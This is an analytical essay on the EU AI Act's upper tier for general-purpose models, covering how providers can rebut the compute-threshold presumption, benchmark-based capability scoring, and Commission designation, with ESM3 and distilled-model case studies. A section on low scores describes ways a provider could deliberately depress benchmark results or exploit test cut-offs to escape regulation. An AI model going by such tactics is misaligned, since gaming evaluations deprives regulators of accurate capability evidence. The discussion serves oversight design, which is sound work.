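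### The hearing and the wait

The European Commission must accept or reject the provider's arguments, and must hear the provider before rejecting them. It derives the duty to hear the provider from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration. In practice, the provider receives a draft decision and can respond to it. It can also see its file, subject to the protection of business secrets. The final decision must give reasons whether the Commission accepts or rejects the arguments, and the Commission lost the Air Liquide case because its decision lacked them.

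Access to the Commission's file may be of limited use to a provider, because its case depends on how its model compares with the most advanced ones, and its competitors hold the best information about those. If the Commission relies on a competitor's confidential test results, the provider may see only a redacted version of the comparison.

Providers facing a fine have more precise rights. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission must give them at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions if they do not pass on its contents. These rules do not cover decisions under Article 52, although a rejection can leave a provider with years of compliance obligations. A provider contesting a classification has to rely on the general principles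 of the Charter and, at most, a clause in the same regulation on time limits that the Commission sets under the Act. That clause requires the Commission to take account of the right to be heard and lets the provider ask for an extension.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The Charter requires EU institutions to handle people's affairs within a "reasonable time". If the Commission takes too long, the provider can call on it to act and, if it still does nothing, go to court. But even a reasonable delay may be long compared with the time an AI model is commercially viable.

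The provider bears the cost of the delay, because filing arguments does not suspend its duties. Suppose it files four weeks before training starts and the Commission takes six months to answer. The model crosses the threshold on about day 36 of training, the run ends on about day 83, and the decision comes ten weeks later. On the simplest reading of the rules, the provider has by then been subject to the upper-tier duties for almost four months. It will have had to assess the model's risks and secure the model against theft, and much of the money it spent doing so is lost even if the Commission accepts its arguments.

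Under the EU's procedure, filing a challenge does not suspend a provider's duties, so a provider with an ordinary model pays for some of the compliance as well as for the proof. This weakens the cost argument for rebuttable thresholds, and a company that expects a slow decision may reasonably conclude that contesting is not worth it. The Commission has a reason to keep the duties in force, because otherwise every provider could postpone them by submitting weak arguments, and the most dangerous models would be free of them in the months around their release.

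### After the decision

If the European Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the model leaves the upper tier. The provider's extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision, not retroactively from the date of filing. This is awkward when the Commission has accepted that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because such a model never met the condition for classification. Under the Guidelines, the presumption still seems to bind the provider until the Commission lifts it.

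After an acceptance, the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that they will. It must also do so if the information behind the decision turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then turn the acceptance into a rejection.

The Commission needs the power to reopen early decisions, since they may rest on forecasts about a model that nobody has trained yet. Suppose the Commission accepts the company's arguments, and the finished model turns out to be as weak as predicted. A year later the company trains it further in mathematics and programming, which takes 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 2.7 × 10^25. Small trials suggest that the model will now come close to the most capable models. The company has to notify the Commission again as soon as it foresees this. It cannot claim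 that the improved version is a new model, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. If the Commission could not reopen its decision, a provider could win a release for a weak early version and keep it after turning that version into a strong one.

Once the Commission accepts a provider's rebuttal, progress by other developers does not undermine that decision, since it only leaves a weak model further behind theirs. The Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds, for example if it gains a great many users.

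A rejection confirms that the model is in the upper tier, and the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but Article 52 gives it no express right to ask the Commission to reconsider. Article 52(5) lets providers request a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated their models under Article 52(4). A provider that notifies the Commission without submitting arguments also has no express right to submit them later, since Article 52(2) lets it present them only "with its notification".

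A model that equals the best when its provider notifies the Commission may be far behind them two years later. The provider then has a good argument based on the model's capabilities but no clear procedure for making it, which is a strange gap in a system whose standard rises over time. Article 52 does not forbid the Commission from considering a late request. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait for it to raise the threshold, which would free a group of older models from the presumption at once.

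### Contests so far

No contest under Article 52(2), whether pending, accepted or rejected, had become public by early December 2026. By then the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of upper-tier models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, so the Office evidently had a working view of which models are in the upper tier.

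The lack of public cases is weak evidence of how many providers have contested the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it receives or its decisions on them. If a provider won, its model would simply not appear on the list.

Providers also have good reasons not to contest the presumption. The leading developers cannot honestly argue that their models fall short of the presumed capabilities, and many test and secure their models anyway. The companies with the best case are those that used a great deal of compute to train a disappointing model. They would have to document for a regulator that the model is well behind its competitors, which may contradict what their sales staff are telling customers.

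## What evidence could rebut the presumption

A provider that contests the presumption on capability has to compare its model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It usually hasn't trained its own model yet, and it has only public information about the others. Capability tests are the most direct evidence for this comparison. A provider can also compare training compute, but that is much weaker evidence.

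### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The first model above the EU's threshold was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training it took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At that time almost any model above the threshold was among the best in the world, so its provider would have had little basis for rebutting the presumption. But Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the threshold.

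Epoch AI's latest count, from mid-2025, lists 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. Its *Data on AI Models* gives an average of about two new such models a month during 2024. At that pace, about 36 more would have appeared by December 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. These figures are worldwide, and some of the models may never reach the EU market.

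Many of these models used far less compute than the largest. Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of its 33 models, and 19 of those used less than a tenth of the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP it attributes to xAI's Grok-3. As the frontier advances and the threshold stays fixed, each year's notifications should include more models that providers can plausibly argue are well behind the frontier.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. Heim and Koessler had also recommended updating compute thresholds and adding other metrics. The case for raising the EU's threshold is that the provider of each ordinary model above it must either comply or contest the presumption, and each contest takes up officials' time.

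The case for leaving the number alone became stronger in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in training methods. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

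Even with that reservation, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, released in 2025. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption from some of the models the upper tier is meant to cover.

Better methods also mean that a company training a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 probably gets one far more capable than GPT-4. Even if that model would have alarmed legislators in 2023, the company could have a good argument that it lags behind the frontier, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models. This relative definition makes sense if the main worry is unfamiliar abilities, which appear in the leading models first. It makes less sense if the worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon, since that help is just as dangerous when a better model exists.

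Keeping the 10^25 FLOP threshold is defensible if providers of ordinary models can leave the upper tier with little effort or expense. Officials need a workable way to measure capability to make that possible.

### The Joint Research Centre's method

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes one such method. It combines a model's results on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. Officials then compare this score with a reference model's. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

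A benchmark qualifies if researchers generally accept it, it measures general abilities or adds a missing one, and providers can obtain it and run it cheaply. As a rough guide to cost, the authors suggest $1,000 or three days of one skilled person's work. They propose six benchmarks and use four of them in a demonstration on 33 models:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
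- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

The other two, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, test whether a model can carry out longer software and machine-learning tasks with tools. Both are expensive, so the proposal is to use only a subset of each.

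The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises many related measurements in a few numbers. Suppose each model is a dot on a chart, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. Models that are good at one are usually good at the other, so the dots form a long cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is the single number that keeps the most variation between models. With four benchmarks, the same calculation takes place in four dimensions.

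A benchmark with widely spread scores would dominate this calculation, so Hobbhahn and colleagues first put all four on a common scale. For each benchmark i, they subtract the average result of all the models, m_i, and divide by a measure of spread, s_i. If x_i is a model's result and p_i is the coefficient from the principal component analysis, then

Score = Σ p_i × (x_i − m_i) / s_i

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the benchmarks. An average model scores zero. Once the table of models is complete, m_i, s_i and p_i are fixed, and the formula reduces to a weighted sum. For the 33 models it is

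Score = 2.60 × x_1 + 3.27 × x_2 + 2.30 × x_3 + 1.98 × x_4 − 5.25

where x_1 to x_4 are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the results, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. On the common scale the four benchmarks count almost equally, so a simple average would probably rank the models in much the same way.

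Their reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they call an arbitrary choice. Suppose the company training a model for Europe's smaller languages expects the results in the third column below. Each contribution to the score is the weight multiplied by the result.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o's result | Company's result | GPT-4o's contribution | Company's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 0.70 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
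| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 0.41 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 0.86 | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | −5.25 |
| **Score** | | | **0.98** | **0.76** |

The company's model is slightly better than GPT-4o at mathematics but has a lower score overall, so by this measure it lacks high-impact capabilities. (With unrounded weights, GPT-4o's score is 0.99.)

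The result depends heavily on the reference model, and that choice alone could decide whether a provider rebuts the presumption, whatever evidence it submits. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two score at least as high as OpenAI's o1-preview, which scores 2.79. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would already have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. They leave the choice to the enforcement authority, which would make it on legal, policy and risk grounds.

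A capability threshold also has borderline cases. Mistral Large scores 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would catch up if it did two percentage points better on GPQA-diamond. In a check of the method, adding random errors with a typical size of 2.5 points to the results changed the order of only about nine of the 528 possible pairs of models. But errors of that size typically move a model's score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. The method can separate weak models from strong ones, but it can't settle close cases. This suits a legal test that requires manifest doubt, since a provider should need a clear gap to succeed.

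A single score can also hide a model's dangerous abilities in particular fields. A model that gets 70% on GPQA-diamond, a result only o1-preview beats in the table, would score only 0.61 overall if it got 65% on MMLU-Pro, 30% on MATH-level-5 and 60% on HumanEval. Its provider could then use its poor mathematics and programming results to show that it isn't among the most advanced models, although it may know as much biology and chemistry as the best. Officials should therefore also look at the separate results, particularly in the fields where misuse would do most harm.

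### When a low score misleads

One low score in the demonstration came from a faulty test. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored −2.66 and came third from last, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, scored 1.83. R1 kept running out of its text allowance before it could submit an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their testing of R1 was broken, but a provider seeking a low score would have no reason to look for such a fault. Officials need the full test transcripts, or the means to repeat the tests, before they can treat a failed test as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

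Saturated benchmarks cause a different error. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum, and they thought HumanEval might already be saturated in May 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

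Benchmark saturation mostly hurts honest providers, because it can hide how far their models trail the leaders. If the leading models score 99% on an easy test and a provider's model scores 94%, the models look similar, even if the provider's model would fail nearly all of the harder tasks that the leaders can do. The provider can submit results from harder tests, but officials may then suspect it of choosing the ones on which its model does worst. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the authority choose the benchmarks and update them, along with the reference model, every six months. Ho and colleagues offer a statistical method that puts models on one scale even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks, which would help when a competitor has published results only on older ones.

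Six months may be too long between updates. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A provider that relies on an old reference model understates the frontier and weakens its own case.

Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a provider contesting the presumption wants low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways of getting them. The provider can make the model worse at the tested tasks, or test a capable model in a way that doesn't bring out its abilities. They would prohibit providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, prescribe how to run each test, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch cheating. If the regulator uses the provider's stated methods and gets substantially higher scores,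 the regulator's results should prevail.

They also expect concern for reputation to deter cheating, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This deterrent works only for scores that customers see. A provider could submit one set of results to the Commission in confidence and advertise another, so officials should at least compare the two.

One proposal for saving money on testing would make cheating easier. A provider would first run only MMLU-Pro, and a model below 65% would need no further tests. Models below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 would drop out at the next stage. These percentages are illustrative, but any such cut-off lets a provider avoid further tests by deliberately doing badly on one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 1.34 overall, well above GPT-4o, but gets only 68.4% on MMLU-Pro. Losing four points there would have ended its assessment.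 Officials could reduce the problem by keeping some test questions secret or by running the full set of tests on a random sample of low scorers.

The comparison also depends on the tools each model is given. A model that can run programs and edit files will solve software tasks that it would fail if it could only write text. For the tests of longer tasks, Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every model a command line, a way to run Python code and a file editor. They don't insist on the best possible tools, because they want to compare models rather than find the limits of each. This is fair to the provider only if its competitors' results come from similar tools. Published results for leading models often come from elaborate set-ups, so a provider that compares them with its own model's results from basic tools will exaggerate the gap between the models.

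### Forecasts made before training

A provider that notifies the Commission before training a model can only forecast the model's results from smaller versions of it. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that predicting capabilities in this way "is still elusive".

Small errors in a company's benchmark forecast can greatly change the model's predicted score. The four weights in the formula add up to 10.15, so if the forecast is three percentage points too low on every benchmark, the score is about 0.30 too low. The finished model would score 1.07 instead of the predicted 0.76, putting it above GPT-4o. A forecast is persuasive only if the gap it predicts is much larger than its likely error.

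Forecasts work best for pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress by the pretraining loss, which falls as the model's predictions improve. Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

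Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show how much that omission can matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, a provider that had used pretraining loss to forecast o3's capabilities would have expected o3 to be weaker than GPT-4.5.

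A provider should put its small versions through the same later training planned for the full model, and base its forecast for the full model on the results. It should also state how much reinforcement learning and fine-tuning it plans. If it has trained models before, it can show officials how accurate its earlier forecasts were, which is probably the best evidence that the new forecast is credible.

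Other companies may improve the model after release, especially if its parameters are public. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and no later improvements. The leading models benefit from later improvements too, so the potential for improvement does not by itself defeat a rebuttal. But a provider has not shown that its model is behind if it compares the unimproved model with competitors' finished products.

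### Compute figures as evidence

Comparing a model's training compute with that of the leading developers' models can be very misleading. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B both have well-documented training compute. Llama used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times Qwen's 0.79 × 10^25, but in the demonstration by Hobbhahn and colleagues, Qwen scored 1.11 and Llama only 0.52. With GPT-4o as the reference, Qwen has high-impact capabilities although it is below the EU's threshold, while Llama is above the threshold and does not have them.

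OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score in the demonstration, 3.11, though Epoch AI thinks its training probably used less than 10^25 FLOP because the model is so small. If training compute is this poor a guide to how models rank, a provider can't prove much by showing that it used less compute than its competitors.

The provider would also have to know how much compute its competitors used, and few of them publish this. Epoch AI considers even its most confident compute records accurate only to within a factor of three. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If a leading model actually took 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP but the public estimate was 2 × 10^26, a provider that used 2.3 × 10^25 would seem to have used about a ninth as much compute when it had used more than a quarter as much.

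Some of these estimates are themselves based on benchmark results. Epoch AI infers a model's compute this way when the developer has disclosed too little, as it did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others. A provider that cites such an estimate alongside a comparison of benchmark results is using the same evidence twice. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, although the model's actual compute is below it.

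A provider knows a lot about its own compute, and if its estimate is only a little above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more careful accounting might bring it below. The Commission allows a 30% error, so this can help only a provider whose estimate is at most about 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, because 30% less than that is 10^25. Six of the 25 models with figures on Epoch AI's list are in that range. A corrected total of 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP would free such a provider from the presumption, but it would not be evidence of what the model can do.

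## How a regulator designates models below the threshold

If a provider's corrected estimate is 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption does not apply, but the Commission can still move the model into the upper tier by designating it. Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act requires "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models but sets no minimum for training compute, so the Commission can designate models far below the threshold.

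The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the Act that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risks through its reach, scalability or scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes or divide a long task into steps. A company can add scaffolding or a million users without further training, so neither changes the compute figure.

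### Commission initiative and qualified alerts

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, its body of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 90* (online text) lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect, even without proof, that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The alert must include the panel's reasons, the relevant facts and a point of contact at the provider.

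Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the panel's rules, under which an alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The panel can later correct or withdraw an alert. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), only one-third of the members are needed to authorise a request that the Commission demand documents from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse the request.

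An alert allows the European Commission, once it has informed the board of member-state representatives, to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures, but it does not change the model's classification. The Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but under Article 90 the Commission "may" use these powers and is not required to.

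The articles are not fully consistent. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model after an alert on the first ground, a concrete risk. It does not mention alerts on the second, although a suspicion that a model belongs in the upper tier is the more obvious reason to designate it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* reproduces an explanatory paragraph that describes alerts as serving this purpose. The gap probably has little practical effect, since the Commission can respond to an alert on the second ground by designating the model on its own initiative.

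### The seven criteria

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must take into account. They are lettered (a) to (g) in the version reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

The first three criteria concern what went into the model: (a) the number of parameters, (b) the quality or size of the training data and (c) training compute. They overlap because the number of parameters and the number of tokens together largely determine the compute. Data quality is the exception, and it can explain why a small model performs unusually well. Criterion (c) also lets officials work from a model's estimated cost, training time or energy use, which helps when the provider has not disclosed its compute.

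Criterion (d) covers the model's modalities, meaning the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images. It also refers to specific types of data, such as biological sequences, and to thresholds for high-impact capabilities "for each modality", though it doesn't give any. The reference to separate thresholds suggests that officials may compare an image generator with the best image generators, even if it can't generate text.

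Criterion (e) comes closest to measuring capability directly. It covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. The combined benchmark score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would fit under this criterion, but a regulator would also need separate tests of autonomy, because the four benchmarks in their demonstration consist of questions and short programming tasks.

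The last two criteria concern a model's reach. Under (f) the Commission considers whether that reach gives the model a high impact on the EU's internal market, and under (g) it considers the number of registered end-users.

The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no minimum for any of them. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so a provider below the threshold can't calculate whether it is at risk of designation. This uncertainty follows from the purpose of the power, which is to cover models that a single number would miss. The Commission could make the outcome easier to predict by using its power under Article 52(4) to specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

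### A second presumption, for reach

Criterion (f) contains its own presumption. If a provider has made its model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU, the Commission must presume that the model has a high impact on the internal market. The number of users is the basic fact, and the impact is the presumed fact.

This presumption has a much weaker effect than the one attached to 10^25 FLOP. It settles only one of the seven criteria, and a provider that reaches 10,000 business users doesn't have to notify anyone. The Act also doesn't specify how to rebut the presumption. A provider would presumably do so when the Commission hears from it before deciding, for example by showing that most of its registered customers have never used the model.

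The words "made available" may make the presumption too broad. If a cloud company offers fifty models to its 15,000 registered business customers in the EU, each model has arguably been made available to all 15,000, even one that only twelve of them use. The word "registered" may make the presumption too narrow for models that anyone can download, because such a model could run inside tens of thousands of companies that never registered with its provider.

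*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model through an app or a programming interface. Providers above certain thresholds would report monthly user counts. These counts would measure reach better than registrations do, although a provider may not know how many people use a product that another company has built on its model.

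Röttger and colleagues worry mainly about bias. A widely used model that always argues for one side of a political question, or gives misleading answers about climate change, may have a large effect on society even if its effect on each user is tiny. This can happen with a model far from the frontier. They think such harms are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, since reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they consider it almost certain that these harms are already occurring.

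It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or" an impact, and Recital 111 likewise treats a significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. However, the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but mediocre model lacks. The text seems to favor allowing designation for reach alone, because otherwise the words "or an impact" would have no function.

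The duties fit a company designated for its reach less well. It would have to protect its model against theft, even though that does little about political bias.

### The decision and its effects

Article 52 doesn't describe the designation procedure or set a deadline for it, so a provider facing designation has to rely on the same general Charter rights as one contesting the presumption.

The upper-tier duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, so they do not cover the months when the model was on the market but nobody had assessed it. This is fair to a company that could not have known the outcome, but the duties may begin only after the harm has occurred, particularly if the model's parameters are already public.

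A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. For example, a provider whose model was designated on 1 March 2027 could first apply on 1 September 2027. If the Commission confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could apply again on 1 June 2028.

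A large fall in the number of users should count as a new reason, as should progress by competitors, since the standard is relative to the most advanced models. A mistake in the original decision is not a new reason, and a provider that wants it corrected has to go to court. It is less clear whether better tests of an unchanged model should count, because they provide new evidence about the same abilities.

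Designation under Article 52(4) is different from the Commission's power under Article 52(1) to designate a model that it should have been told about. The Guidelines attach different consequences to the two:

| | Designation under Article 52(4) | Designation under Article 52(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | The provider failed to notify |
| Upper-tier duties begin | When the Commission informs the provider | When the model met the condition for the upper tier |
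| Possible fine for not notifying | No | Yes |
| Right to request reassessment after six months | Yes | No |

A model below the threshold that matches the best models in the world could arguably fall under either Article 52(1) or Article 52(4), because Article 52(1), read literally, required its provider to notify the Commission. But the Commission's own Guidelines read that duty more narrowly, and it could hardly punish a provider for following them, so Article 52(4) is the appropriate route.

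### Who has to prove what

The Commission has to establish that a model below the threshold belongs in the upper tier, while the provider of a model above it has to demonstrate that its model doesn't. If officials never look at a model, its tier depends only on which side of the threshold it falls.

Suppose the evidence gives each of the two nearly identical models, trained with 0.99 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, a 40% chance of having high-impact capabilities. Suppose also that a provider must show a 75% likelihood that its model lacks them, while the Commission must show that a model more likely than not has them. The model above the threshold stays in the upper tier because its provider can show only a 60% likelihood, and the model below it stays in the lower tier because the Commission can show only 40%. The two models would also be treated differently at any other probability between 25% and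 50%. Both standards are assumptions, since the Act states neither as a percentage, but any demanding standard for providers leaves a range of probabilities in which models with the same evidence end up in different tiers.

Designation therefore removes the unequal treatment of near-identical models only when the evidence of capability is fairly strong. Even then, the Commission can decline to act, because under Article 52(4) it "may" designate a model but doesn't have to. A company whose model was trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP has no right under the Act to insist that a competitor's model be designated too.

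It makes sense for the Commission to bear the burden of proof for models below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. These models far outnumber those above it, and most are plainly ordinary. Requiring every provider to prove that its model is ordinary would be expensive, and officials would learn little from it. But providers hold most of the evidence, so the Commission's ability to designate a model depends heavily on its powers to demand documents and test models.

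### ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models, available through EvolutionaryScale, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help researchers design vaccines and treatments. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could also help someone design a biological weapon, and that its provider should be subject to the upper-tier duties.

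ESM3's published training compute is about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the threshold. That figure is probably for the largest version. The smallest version, which anyone can download, must have used far less. It has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual approximation.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Easing several steps matters because an attacker has to complete them all. If each of seven independent steps had a 50% chance of success, the attack would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising the chance to 60% for four of the steps would double that to about 1.6%.

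These numbers are only illustrative, and the paper's argument also rests on subjective judgements. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their ratings empirically and that their model combines obstacles such as obtaining materials and laboratory access into a single step. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. A plausible argument that a model is dangerous may justify an alert, but the Commission would need firmer evidence to designate the model.

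Several Annex XIII criteria nevertheless support designating ESM3. The annex names biological sequences as a relevant type of input and output, and published research presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design. If officials can judge each modality by its own standard, ESM3's training compute, at a tenth of the threshold, does not prevent designation. The model's reach provides weaker support, since a specialised scientific tool is unlikely to have 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

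The larger obstacle is that the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, so it must first establish that ESM3 is one, and no presumption helps it do so. ESM3 meets the compute part of the Guidelines' indicative criterion, but it generates proteins rather than language, images or video. The Commission explains that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it gives a model built only for physical systems as an example of one outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that this criterion probably excludes ESM3 from the general-purpose class, and therefore from the upper tier.

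The Act itself is less clear about whether ESM3 counts as general. Recital 98 says that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict missing parts of the data. ESM3 is trained this way, and even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. It can also do many different things with proteins. But Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its examples, and the Act doesn't say whether a wide range of tasks within one science amounts to "significant generality".

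Qureshi and colleagues identify four options. The Commission could read the definition broadly and designate ESM3 now, which they consider the easiest short-term remedy. It could revise the Guidelines, for example by adding a test for models that are general within a specialised field. The legislature could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose. Or the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

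The first option is legally possible because the Guidelines don't bind providers or the courts, and they allow for exceptions. But EvolutionaryScale could quote the Commission's reasoning against the Commission, so revising the Guidelines first would be safer. Changing Annex XIII would not help, because the definition of a general-purpose model is in Article 3. None of these steps would retrieve the copies of the smallest version that people have already downloaded. The provider can more easily control the larger versions, which users reach through a service with safety filters.

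### A distilled language model

A hypothetical language model with about the same training compute presents the opposite problem. A company distils a model with 20 billion parameters from a leading model that another developer has released openly. Training it on 8 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The leading model's training compute doesn't count towards the total, so the small model is at about a tenth of the threshold.

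This model is clearly general-purpose, since the Guidelines give a broadly trained text model at 10^24 FLOP as an example of one. The Commission can move directly to assessing whether its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Suppose the model scores within two percentage points of its parent on science and mathematics questions but completes only half as many long software tasks. The Commission could cite the first result, and the provider could cite the second. If the provider has advertised the model as "as good as the best", the Commission could cite that too. The Commission would have to run demanding tests of its own, and if the results were evenly balanced, the model would stay in the lower tier.

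The model's reach could strengthen the Commission's case for designation. A small model is cheap to run, so this one might soon have 12,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could then presume a high impact on the internal market and rely less on the capability tests, if impact can count independently of capability.

The result might differ if the parent's developer had also made the small model, because the Commission might then count it as part of the parent's lifecycle. If the parent was already in the upper tier, the small model might then belong there without designation. The Guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, but they don't settle whether a distilled model with its own large training run would be treated this way.

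### Designations by December 2026

The Commission's announcements up to late November 2026 give no sign that it has used this power or that the panel has issued a qualified alert. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classifies ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that separate law and has no bearing on the AI Act's tiers.

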